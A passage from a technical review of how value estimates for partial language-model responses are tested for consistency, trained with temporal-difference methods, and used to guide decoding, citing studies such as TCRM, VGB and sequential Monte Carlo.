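Checks on means or single thresholds can miss errors elsewhere in a forecast distribution. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster gives every distribution the correct mean but twice the correct standard deviation. The revisions to the mean are uncorrelated and average zero, so the forecasts pass Nordhaus's test.

Wilkinson and Ferro therefore define consistency for the full distribution. Let F₁ to Fₙ be successive forecasts of one outcome Y. The sequence is auto-calibrated if, at every point i,

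Fᵢ = the distribution of Y given F₁, …, Fᵢ

Ordinary reliability compares the latest forecast with the success rate among all responses that received it. Auto-calibration also requires the forecast to match the success rate among responses that had the same earlier forecasts. The opening example fails this requirement because responses with a late forecast of 0.7 succeed 90% of the time if the early forecast was 0.7, but only 50% if it was 0.3. An estimator can be auto-calibrated without using all of the text, as long as it keeps using whatever information went into its earlier forecasts.

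They prove that a sequence is auto-calibrated exactly when F₁, …, Fₙ, followed by the outcome, form a martingale, with the outcome treated as a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed result. Auto-calibration implies the martingale property by the law of iterated expectations. Conversely, if the sequence is a martingale, its last step implies that Fₙ is the correct distribution for the outcome given F₁, …, Fₙ. Since Fₙ₋₁ is the expected value of Fₙ given the forecasts up to Fₙ₋₁, it is also correct given those forecasts, and the same argument applies at each earlier step back to F₁.

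The theorem leads to a test based on the PIT, introduced above for numerical rewards. Normally, the PIT needs an observation for each forecast, but every forecast in the sequence shares the same one. Wilkinson and Ferro solve this by drawing synthetic observations from the forecasts themselves. With a 0-or-1 reward, an estimate of 0.6 and a next estimate of 0.9, the test works as follows:

1. The analyst draws a synthetic outcome from the next forecast, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.
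2. The analyst calculates the PIT of this draw under the current forecast. A draw of 0 gives a random number between 0 and 0.4, and a draw of 1 gives a random number between 0.4 and 1.
3. The analyst repeats this for each neighbouring pair of forecasts and uses the real outcome for the last forecast.
4. A standard statistical test then checks whether the PIT values are uniform and independent.

If the estimates that follow 0.6 average 0.6, the synthetic outcome equals 1 in 60% of cases, as the current forecast predicts, so the PIT values are uniform. In the opening example, 71% of the synthetic PIT values would fall below 0.3 or above 0.7, instead of the 60% expected if they were uniform. With 400 independent prompts, the difference is more than four standard errors.

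The test can also detect the overly wide distributions that Nordhaus's test misses, though mainly near the end. Wilkinson and Ferro convert the synthetic PIT values to a normal scale, on which the values should have a variance of 1. For the overly wide distributions, the variance is 0.625 with one update left before the last forecast, but 0.93 with ten left, which would be hard to distinguish from 1 in a small sample.

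Only the last PIT value for each response depends on the real outcome. If an analyst mistakenly matched 40 consistent estimates per response with the grades of unrelated responses, the mistake would affect only one in 40 PIT values, and a test on all of them would probably pass. The last value therefore needs its own test, and the analyst should still check ordinary reliability. Wilkinson and Ferro also construct three forecasts whose neighbouring pairs pass the test, although the first and third are inconsistent. Repeating the test on widely spaced forecasts can reveal such errors.

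### What the test would need for text

Wilkinson and Ferro illustrate their test with constructed examples, and no published study appears to have applied it to value estimates. For a 0-or-1 reward, the test would need only the estimates and the final grades of unguided responses, and no rollouts. For a numerical reward, the estimator must predict a full distribution, so a raw reward-model score would not be enough.

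Fraction complete is a good default for choosing points on a skill curve, but it can make a consistent estimator look inconsistent because it depends on a final length that nobody knows in advance. Suppose half the responses to a prompt end at token 200 and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest continue to token 800 and succeed 30% of the time. If the text gives no earlier clue to its length, the correct estimate is 0.6 up to token 200 and 0.3 for responses that continue. At 30% complete, the short responses are at token 60 with an estimate of 0.6, and the long ones are at token 240 with an estimate of 0.3. The average estimate therefore appears to fall from 0.6 to 0.45, even though every estimate is correct.

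Measuring at fixed token counts avoids this, as long as finished responses stay in the sample, each with its outcome as its final value. At token 240, the short responses average 0.9 and the long ones 0.3, which gives the correct average of 0.6. Dropping the finished responses would create another false decline.

Using one response per prompt is safest because the usual tests assume independent PIT values. If grading is expensive, the analyst can run the synthetic part of the test without grades. Regnier notes the same advantage for wind forecasts, since a storm's strongest gust may miss every working instrument.

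### Why smooth estimates are not necessarily better

Meteorologists use the term "jumpiness" for large swings between successive forecasts of the same event. Jumpy forecasts are awkward for users, who may prepare for a storm on Monday, stand down on Tuesday and start again on Wednesday. Typical measures of jumpiness add up the sizes of the revisions or count how often they change direction. But these measures alone do not show how much a forecast should change, and a forecast that never changed would get a perfect score.

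Regnier reports that, as Hurricane Sandy approached, the US National Hurricane Center's daily probabilities of tropical-storm-force winds in New York City on 29 October 2012 were 0.14, 0.31, 0.42, 0.80 and 0.92. The winds did arrive. The probabilities only rise, so the sequence looks smooth by one measure, but its squared revisions add up to 0.21, compared with the 0.12 expected from the first forecast. The sequence could come from a good system or from one that reacts too slowly. Regnier (2018) later studied many such sequences in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* and found evidence that the centre could improve its wind probabilities without new predictors.

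Nordhaus, quoted by Regnier, wrote that "efficient forecasts appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly". If the value of the notebook solution drops from 0.80 to 0.20 after the bracket slip, a good estimate should drop just as sharply. An estimator that moves only halfway to the new value at each step would give 0.50, then 0.35, then 0.275. Using these estimates, a system that abandons responses below 0.3 would generate two unnecessary steps before stopping.

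Smoothing can still help when the swings in the estimates come from random error. To see whether it does, the analyst can check whether revisions tend to reverse, whether the estimates move more in total than expected, and whether smoothing improves the Brier score on new prompts.

### Predictable updates in language models' stated beliefs

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for predictable updates in language models' reasoning. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each reasoning step supported a given answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

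The Martingale Score is the slope M in a regression of the change in belief on the belief before the change:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

A consistent sequence would have an expected slope, M, of zero. If M is 0.10, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more than a belief of 0.2 does at the next step, so opposing beliefs move further apart, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference. M averaged 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no special instructions.

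On forecasting questions, a larger score went with less accurate predictions. He and colleagues did not find this relationship for paper decisions.

The judge, GPT-4o, is a possible source of error. Random errors in the prior belief would tend to make M negative, so they cannot explain the positive results. But if the judge gave more extreme ratings just because it had read more arguments for one side, M would be positive even if the model's confidence had not changed. Other judge models and two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but they could all share this tendency.

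The study tests beliefs expressed in the text, not value estimates, so it does not show that value estimators become entrenched. But the same regression would work on them. In the opening example, the slope is −1 because the late forecast averages 0.5 whatever the early one was. The analyst should also check the constant, since an estimator whose forecasts fell by 0.1 at every step would still have a slope of zero.

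## Does training successive estimates to agree improve them?

Temporal consistency can be a training target as well as a test. The true value of a prefix equals the expected value one step later, so a developer can train each estimate to match the next one instead of the final reward. In published comparisons, this training has usually made early estimates more accurate, but estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

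### Two training targets

Monte Carlo training, the usual method for value models, compares every estimate in a response with the final reward. Temporal-difference (TD) training, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, compares each estimate with the next one, except for the last, which it compares with the final reward. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this use of one learned estimate to train another "bootstrapping".

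Developers can also mix the two. Working backwards from the final reward, they set

target = λ × (next step's target) + (1 − λ) × (next estimate)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives pure TD training, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo training.

Suppose a model attempts the notebook problem in three steps. It writes the equation, expands the bracket correctly and then makes a mistake in the last line, so the reward is 0.

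| After | Current estimate | Monte Carlo target | TD target | Target with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Bracket | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Last line | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model writes a correct equation, follows it with a good step and then makes a mistake, Monte Carlo training lowers the estimate for the equation because of the mistake, while TD training raises it because of the good step. Over many solutions, both targets for the equation average 0.80, provided the later estimates are exact. But the Monte Carlo target is always 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.16, while the TD target is 0.95 or 0.20, with a variance of 0.09. Because of this lower variance, TD training needs fewer solutions to reach the same precision.

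The drawback is bias. If the estimates after the second and third steps are 0.04 too high on average, the TD target for the first step is also 0.04 too high. The mixed target is 0.03 too high, and the Monte Carlo target is still correct on average.

### When agreement reduces error

*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the benefit can be in an artificial example. A sequence passes through several layers, each with W possible states. It moves from each state to a random state in the next layer, and from the last layer it succeeds or fails with equal chance, so the true value of every state is 0.5.

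Monte Carlo training estimates the value of a first-layer state from only the sequences that started there, about one in W, where W is the number of states per layer. TD training uses the values of the second-layer states, which sequences from every starting state help to estimate. As the number of sequences grows, the expected squared error of the TD estimate approaches 1/W of that of the Monte Carlo estimate. With 20 states per layer and 20,000 sequences, the standard error would be about 0.016 for Monte Carlo and 0.0035 for TD.

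This advantage requires sequences that start differently to pass through the same states later. That cannot happen when each state is an exact prefix, because a prefix includes all the text so far. Suppose ten responses share an opening. Six continue with line A, and five of those succeed. Four continue with line B, and one of those succeeds. Monte Carlo estimates the opening's value as 6/10. TD takes the weighted average of the two continuations' values, 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/4, which is also 0.60.

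Any gain for text must therefore come from the neural network treating similar prefixes alike, such as two solutions that reach the same equation in different words. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to language models. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), whose work they build on, conclude in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* that TD can reduce error enormously or not at all, depending on the problem. They also prove that TD can greatly improve estimates of the difference in value between two states. Guided decoding uses such differences to choose between continuations.

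### Tests on text

Mudgal and colleagues had already used TD training for guided decoding, with a squared-error loss. Maystre and colleagues use cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the estimator gave the actual outcome. When the target is itself a probability, such as the next estimate, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms for the two possible outcomes, weighted by the target probability of each.

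The first tests used small language models to classify documents from their opening words. On a set of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, accuracy after four tokens was 27.7% with training on the final label alone and 33.4% with the λ mixture. With the full text, the mixture was slightly worse, at 88.5% against 89.0%. On the three other data sets, it was better at every length reported, usually by less than three percentage points. The best λ for accuracy on full texts was between 0.8 and 0.98, which is far from pure TD and means that the target came from about 4 to 49 tokens ahead on average.

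The test closest to reward estimation used grade-school maths problems and the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. After only eight tokens of a solution, the estimator trained with the mixture had an AUC of almost 0.70, clearly better than the one trained on final outcomes. The researchers then started twice as many solutions as they needed, paused each after ten tokens, and completed only the half with the higher estimates. This used 23% to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-N selection at the same accuracy.

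The training set contained one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Learning which problems were hard therefore could not improve the estimator's predictions in training, so its early AUC probably reflects the text of the solutions more than David's four-token result does. But this balancing also makes its outputs unreliable as forecasts. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, the correct forecast before the first token is 0.90, but the balanced data train the estimator to predict 0.50. A prefix of the same problem's solution with a true value of 0.95 would get about 0.68. No single correction for all problems could fix this, because the size of the shift depends on each problem's success rate.

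### Reward models that predict their own final score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* applies both targets to an ordinary reward model. Its method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the standard objective of scoring the preferred response higher in each pair of complete responses, and adds two penalties. The lookahead penalty, which corresponds to Monte Carlo training, is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score. The smoothness penalty, which corresponds to TD, is the squared difference between each score and the next.

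With both penalties, training changes only the earlier score. If it also changed the later one, the penalty would be lowest when each score was halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, like the sluggish forecasts in the previous section.

The main test measured how often the model scored the preferred response in a pair higher, first from half of each response and then from all of it. The table also includes the λ mixture from Maystre and colleagues, adapted to reward models.

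| Base model | Halfway: standard | Halfway: λ mixture | Halfway: TCRM | Final: standard | Final: TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
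| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | Not reported | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

For the largest model, halfway accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9% while final accuracy held steady. The two smallest models gained much less. At those sizes, an alternative method that scores text by how much training has raised its probability was more accurate than TCRM halfway, at 73.6% and 75.3%, but about six percentage points less accurate at the end.

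Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain these gains, but differences in who wrote the responses might. The forecasts refer to whatever mixture of writers produced the training data, not to one stated base model. If a stronger model wrote many of the preferred responses, half a response could be enough to recognise its style. A TCRM model based on Llama had a halfway accuracy of 84.6% on pairs from its own training source, but only 71.1% and 58.0% on two other preference data sets. Its final accuracy fell by a similar amount.

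Tests of each penalty alone show that smooth scores are not necessarily informative. With Llama, a smoothness weight of 0.1 cut the average squared change between neighbouring scores from 7.98 to 0.05, but halfway accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 61.1%. Increasing the weight to 3 raised halfway accuracy to 82.1% but lowered final accuracy by about one percentage point. With the lookahead penalty, halfway accuracy reached 77.9% at a weight of 0.01, with no loss of final accuracy. One likely reason is that the lookahead penalty connects early scores directly to the final one, whereas the smoothness penalty passes information back one token at a time.

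### Checking the scores by position

The paper also checks whether TCRM's scores behave like conditional expectations at each hundredth of a response. It measures three things:

1. The bias, or average score minus final score, which should be zero.
2. The average squared error, which should fall as more of the response is written.
3. The correlation between the current score and the residual, which is the final score minus the current one. This should be zero, because otherwise the current score would help predict its own error.

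The squared error fell steadily. It stayed above zero even near the end, because the score often jumps at the special token that closes a response. Until that token appears, the model could still add something wrong.

Early in a response, the scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the text grew. Sorting responses by outcome makes even a perfect estimator look biased, as with the correct notebook solutions in the previous section, so this pattern does not by itself show miscalibration. A forecast of 0.80 halfway through the notebook solution can be exactly right, yet it is 0.20 too low for the solutions that go on to succeed and 0.80 too high for those that fail. The two errors cancel in the full set, since 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.2 × 0.80. Preference labels also depend on text the estimator has not seen yet, because annotators assign them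 after reading the whole response. A fair test would combine the two groups and sort the responses by their current score.

The third check does reveal a fault. The correlation was positive, so responses with high scores tended to finish even higher, and those with low scores even lower. Suppose responses with a current score of 1 finish at 1.4 on average, and those with −1 finish at −1.4. The current scores are then too close to zero, and multiplying them by 1.4 would remove the error. The paper concludes that the model does not make full use of the text, but an error of scale would also produce a positive correlation, and recalibrating the scores at each position could correct that error.

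The paper also calculates this correlation separately for preferred and rejected responses. This split is unlikely to explain a positive result, because in simple cases splitting by outcome lowers the correlation. With a 0-or-1 reward, for example, the residual is 1 minus the estimate among successes and 0 minus the estimate among failures, so its correlation with the estimate is −1 within each group, even for a perfect estimator.

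### Evidence from robots

The maths and preference results measure only ranking. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* measures the values themselves, but for robots. It tests four models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and trains small networks to predict, during each run, whether the robot will complete its task.

The study defines a sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score at one lead time, and proves that the value function minimises it. Like other scores computed separately at each lead time, it cannot show whether estimates contradict one another.

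The study compared TD training with cross-entropy training on the final outcome, testing both on tasks left out of training. For a network with a memory of earlier steps, TD reduced the average Brier score across six combinations of model and robot or simulator from 0.206 to 0.158, although one combination got worse, from 0.148 to 0.163. For a network that reads only the current step, the average improved only from 0.183 to 0.173. On one real robot, exactly half the recorded runs succeeded, so always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25. The network with memory did worse than that after cross-entropy training, scoring 0.288, but scored 0.215 after TD training.

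TD helped less with ranking. For the network without memory, AUC was lower with TD in all six combinations, although the Brier score improved in five. The Brier improvement probably came from better reliability, not from better separation of successes from failures.

The comparison also changed the loss as well as the target, because the TD version used squared error instead of cross-entropy. The researchers chose the settings of the existing methods for the best AUC and those of the TD versions for the best Brier score, which could account for some of the pattern. TD and cross-entropy were about equal early in a robot run and TD did better later, whereas Maystre and colleagues found the largest gains on text for short prefixes. The robot results are a reason to measure Brier scores for TD-trained estimators on text, but they are weak evidence of what those scores would be.

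### Learning prefix values from final outcomes

Early estimates can improve without TD training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trains an estimator called IPVRM by fitting the score of every prefix to the final outcome, which is a Monte Carlo target. An earlier method of the same kind trained only the total score of the complete response, then used parts of that total to judge individual steps. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, training every prefix instead raised the ProcessBench score for finding the first wrong step from 25.4 to 39.1. With 8 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, from 42.2 to 45.6.

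IPVRM's training also pushes the scores of successful and failed responses apart by a fixed margin, and according to the paper, the results are not strictly calibrated probabilities.

After training, IPVRM judges each token by the difference between successive scores. In a test on 2,500 candidate tokens, the prefix scores predicted success with an AUC of 0.64, but the one-token differences had a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome of a single rollout. That correlation is too small to distinguish from zero, though the differences could still be accurate. If a typical token changes the chance of success by 0.01 and about half the rollouts succeed, even exact differences would have a correlation of about 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

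### Agreement with a wrong final estimate

TD training passes the last estimate, with any error in it, back through the response. TCRM is especially prone to this problem because its target is the reward model's own final score. If that score is inflated, as in the earlier example of flattering letters, both penalties push the intermediate scores toward the inflated result, and none of the three checks by position would reveal the error.

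The tests of separate penalties show that estimates can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. With a lookahead weight of 1, the average squared gap between Llama's intermediate and final scores shrank from 11.41 to 0.23, but final accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. The gap is also a poor measure of prediction because halving every score would reduce it by 75%.

In both the work by Maystre and colleagues and the robot study, the last estimate is trained on the actual outcome, which limits the problem on the training data. On unfamiliar prompts, the last estimate can still be wrong. If an estimator gives 0.9 to finished geometry proofs of which only 60% are correct, its earlier estimates for those proofs will also tend toward 0.9, because TD training on other problems has fitted them to predict the last estimate.

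An estimator trained for agreement should do well on a consistency test that leaves out the final grades, because its training rewarded nearly the same thing. Comparing estimates with actual grades on new prompts is more informative. An analyst could train two estimators on the same responses with the same loss, one with λ = 1 and one with a lower λ, and compare their Brier scores and within-prompt skill at each lead time.

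## How do errors at different lead times bias token-by-token guidance?

A good Brier score at every lead time does not guarantee good guidance, because token-by-token guidance depends only on how the estimates for alternative next tokens compare with one another. The reweighting rule introduced earlier is

probability of token y(h) ∝ base model's probability of y(h) × estimate for y(1:h)

with the products rescaled to sum to 1. The tokens that could follow the same prefix are siblings. Suppose two siblings are equally likely under the base model and have true values of 0.6 and 0.3. Exact guidance then chooses the first one 67% of the time. The table shows what happens when the estimates are wrong, with the average squared error, which is the amount the errors add to the expected Brier score.

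| Estimates | Chance of choosing each token | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.30 (exact) | 67% and 33% | 0 |
| 0.84 and 0.42 (both multiplied by 1.4) | 67% and 33% | 0.036 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 (0.3 added to both) | 60% and 40% | 0.090 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 90% and 10% | 0.065 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 50% and 50% | 0.023 |

The inexact estimates with the smallest squared error give no guidance at all, while those with the next smallest guide perfectly.

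Bias here means a departure from the proportions that exact guidance would produce, and it can increase the reward. If the base model finishes the response without guidance after this token, exact guidance succeeds 50% of the time. Guidance with the exaggerated estimates of 0.90 and 0.10 succeeds 57% of the time, but it makes responses that start with the second token much too rare.

### How errors multiply along a response

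Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ideal guided probability of a token is its base probability times V(y(1:h))/V(y(1:h−1)), the ratio of the value after the token to the value before it. The effect of errors follows from this formula by a short derivation. If each estimate equals the true value times (1 + e), then at each step

guided probability / ideal probability = (1 + e) / average of (1 + e) over the siblings

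where the average weights each sibling by its ideal probability. For the estimates of 0.90 and 0.10, the values of 1 + e are 1.5 and 0.33, and their weighted average is 1.11. The first token's probability is therefore 1.5/1.11 = 1.35 times its ideal 67%, which gives 90%. For a complete response, the factors from all the steps multiply together.

Siblings always have the same lead time, so a relative error that depends only on lead time cancels. Estimates could all be 40% too high at token 200 and 20% too low at token 800 without changing any choice. Multiplying all the forecasts at one lead time by the same number therefore has no effect on token-by-token guidance, but adding a constant to them does change the choices, as the table shows. Errors also have little effect where the ideal policy gives one token nearly all the probability, since that token dominates the average and its factor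 is close to 1.

Errors that differ between siblings compound across steps. If they randomly raise or lower a response's probability by about 5% at each of 100 steps, they typically change its overall probability by a factor of about 1.6. If the estimator instead always overrates the same kind of phrase by 5%, and a response uses that kind of phrase at every step, the response becomes about 131 times too likely (1.05^100).

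### When the errors cancel between steps

If the estimates are temporally consistent, so that each one equals the expected next one, most of these factors cancel. Guidance then multiplies each token's base probability by the new estimate divided by the previous one. Over a whole response, every intermediate estimate appears once above the line and once below it, which leaves

guided probability / ideal probability = (1 + e at the end) / (1 + e at the start)

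The system samples as if the estimator's final score were the true reward. If the final score for flattering letters is 0.7 but their true reward is 0.5, guidance gives them 1.4 times too much weight relative to accurately scored letters, whatever their length.

Rohatgi and colleagues support this result in an appendix, where they show that the error in guidance does not grow with the length of the response when the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Without that condition, their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to length. They suggest this explains why estimators designed to be consistent have seemed to guide tokens better than ordinary ones, although the consistent estimators may be harder to train.

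*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) bounds the error in guidance when the estimates are not exactly consistent. If the current estimate and the expected next one never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε, then after t steps the total variation distance between the guided distribution and its target is at most 2tε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it cannot exceed 1. For a 1,000-token response, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.0005, which means an estimate of 0.50 can differ from the expected next one by at most about 0.00025.

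They also prove that, in the worst case, the time any method needs to sample accurately grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With 1,000 steps, this is about 2 for ε = 0.001, 760 for ε = 0.01 and 4 × 10²⁷ for ε = 0.1. With 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 3.6. Guiding whole reasoning steps instead of tokens therefore leaves fewer chances for errors to compound.

### Two small errors with large effects

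Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which guidance fails even though no estimate is far from the truth. In the first, every token is a, b or c with equal probability, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c. Exact guidance never chooses c and chooses a and b equally often. The estimator's only error is that it overrates a prefix by a fixed percentage whenever the latest token is a.

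If the estimate for token a is 10% too high, its share rises from 0.5 to 1.1/2.1 = 0.524. In 10,000 tokens, a appears about 5,238 times instead of 5,000, where the standard deviation is 50. The total variation distance from the ideal is about 0.98, compared with 0.19 for 100 tokens. Every response still gets the full reward, but the responses are less varied. If a stood for a stock phrase, long responses would overuse it even though no single estimate was more than 10% wrong.

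In the second example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target is the tilted distribution with β = 1/H. Exact guidance would choose 1 about 73% of the time. The estimator gives each prefix the correct tilted value of the prefix one token shorter. Prefixes that differ only in their last token therefore get equal estimates, and guidance has no effect. The average reward stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.73.

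A one-token delay would barely show on a skill curve for a 1,000-token response. With a 0-or-1 reward, delayed values would also pass the consistency tests that use only forecasts and outcomes, because they are reliable given the text the estimator has taken into account, and its earlier forecasts do not predict its revisions. But errors cancel between steps only if the estimates are consistent given the whole prefix, including its latest token. Sampling many next steps from one prefix, as described earlier, can detect the delay. In the notebook problem, a one-step-late estimator would still give 0.80 after the bracket slip, then 0.20 after every possible next line.

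### Early errors, late errors and the chance of repair

Early in a long response, a single token usually changes the value very little. For a response with a 0.5 chance of success, the squared changes in value add up to 0.25 on average. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the typical change is 0.016 per token. Two equally likely sibling tokens might then have values of 0.516 and 0.484, so exact guidance would choose the first 51.6% of the time. Overrating the first by 0.05 raises this to 53.9%. The error therefore shifts the choice by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for exact guidance. In real text, a few tokens, such as those in the bracket step, probably account for much of the change, which leaves even smaller differences elsewhere.

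Near the end of a response, each token choice matters more, because one candidate may complete a correct answer and another a wrong one. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is either A, with value 0.6, or B, with value 0.3, and the second decides success. The base model chooses A and B equally often.

| First-token estimates | Last-token estimates | Responses starting with A | Success rate |
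|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 67% | 100% |
| Equal | Exact | 50% | 100% |
| Exact | Equal | 67% | 50% |
| Equal | Equal | 50% | 45% |

Accurate late guidance can recover the reward lost to an early mistake, although the proportions stay wrong. A late mistake can't be corrected because no guidance follows it. An early mistake is also permanent if it leads to a dead end. For example, if B had a value of 0, equal first-token estimates would lose half the responses, however good the later guidance was.

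In a bracket-matching test by Rohatgi and colleagues, some mistakes make a valid ending impossible, whereas language models can often recover from an algebra slip. They generated 1,000 completions of 17 tokens from one opening, using guidance that succeeded about half the time. The first fatal mistake most often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8. Soon after such a mistake, the average estimate fell well below that of the successful completions. The estimator could detect many mistakes shortly after they happened, but a system that only adds tokens can't undo them.

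### Guidance that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that either adds a token or erases the latest one at each move. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the estimate for the longer prefix, as in ordinary guidance. The weight for erasing is the estimate for the current prefix. VGB rescales these weights into probabilities and draws the next move from them.

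If we treat each line of the notebook problem as one token, the one-step-late estimator gives 0.80 after either expansion of the bracket. After the slip, the estimates for the next lines are all 0.20, so VGB erases the slip with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20) = 80%. After the correct expansion, the next estimates are 0.95, so VGB erases it with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%. The late information still helps because VGB compares estimates for prefixes of different lengths.

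In the long run, VGB reaches finished responses in the ideal proportions even if its intermediate estimates are wrong, provided it uses the true reward for finished responses. VGB uses the same estimate to add a token and to erase it, so an inflated estimate increases movement in both directions equally. An error shared by all prefixes of one length no longer cancels at each move, but it affects only how long VGB takes. For example, if estimates at token 200 are 40% too high and those at token 201 are exact, VGB erases from token 200 about 58% of the time instead of 50%.

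The proof extends a 1989 result by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum on random sampling. If every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the process needs roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves to come close to the ideal distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimates off by up to a factor of two therefore multiply the number of moves by up to 16, regardless of length. The process may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the basic version has to restart up to about H times, for a total of around H³ moves. A known modification reduces the total to H².

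Even with H² moves, a 1,000-token response would need on the order of a million, while ordinary guidance needs 1,000. VGB erases half the time even when the values are exact and there is nothing to correct, so it progresses slowly.

### What the experiments found

In the main bracket experiment, a small language model had to complete an unusual opening made only of round brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the estimator on 10,000 of the model's completions. They then drew 3,000 responses with each method, without checking finished responses against the true reward.

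| Method | Correct | Different correct responses | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Keeping the best of 8 sampled tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

The momentum version changes direction less often. VGB takes 393 steps, which is close to the theoretical average of 17² = 289 for a process equally likely to move forwards or backwards to get 17 tokens ahead.

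If the system could check finished responses, ordinary guidance with retries would need about 17/0.58 = 29 steps per correct response, far fewer than VGB. VGB's advantage would then be that it produces responses in more accurate proportions. A test of this on 12 unusual openings gave both methods the true final reward and compared the positions of opening brackets with the ideal distribution. VGB had a smaller error on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for ordinary guidance.

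But it was not much slower to draw complete responses from the base model until one was correct. This simpler method gives the ideal proportions and took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB's advantage should be larger for long responses with rare successes, but we can't tell how large from 17-token bracket strings.

Another experiment tested delayed information directly. The model wrote blocks of four or five random bits, and the last bit of each block showed whether the earlier ones had an acceptable sum. The estimator could easily read the last bit, but the sum was hard to learn. Until the estimator learned it, ordinary guidance had only an even chance of getting each block right, so it would get eight blocks right about once in 256 attempts. After the first stages of the estimator's training, VGB found correct responses faster than ordinary guidance did.

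The gains on ordinary text were less clear. When a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the ideal distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the other method. That difference is only about two standard errors. The two methods had similar results for the types of object in the tests and the number of different tests.

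In the last task, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". The estimator gave zero to any prefix containing an "e" and the same value to all others of equal length, so it could not identify prefixes that would be hard to continue without an "e". One sentence from ordinary guidance included the misspelling "hamburgars", probably because the model had already written most of "hamburgers" before reaching the forbidden letter. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

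### Guiding several responses together

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sequential Monte Carlo, which works with many partial responses at once instead of erasing tokens. The method extends each of N partial responses by one token, then draws N of them at random, with replacement. Each response's weight in the draw is its new reward estimate divided by its previous one. Responses with high weights can be copied several times, while others are dropped.

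The method's distance from the ideal distribution is at most

H × √(C(D + 1)/N)

where C is the largest factor by which exact guidance raises any token's probability, and D measures the error in the estimates. With H = 100, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes four million partial responses. That is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer in practice. Its advantage over VGB is that the partial responses can run in parallel, so the elapsed time grows in proportion to H instead of at least H². Golowich and colleagues also prove that every method of this type needs more partial responses as H grows, even when all the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth, unless it uses later estimates to choose between earlier prefixes.

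In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 64-token stories guided by estimates that at first favoured a different style, such as a news article, and became exact by the last token. Across 50 such estimators, those with larger errors produced distributions further from the target, even though all of them scored the finished text correctly. The error shrank on the same schedule each time, so the result does not separate the effects of early and late errors.

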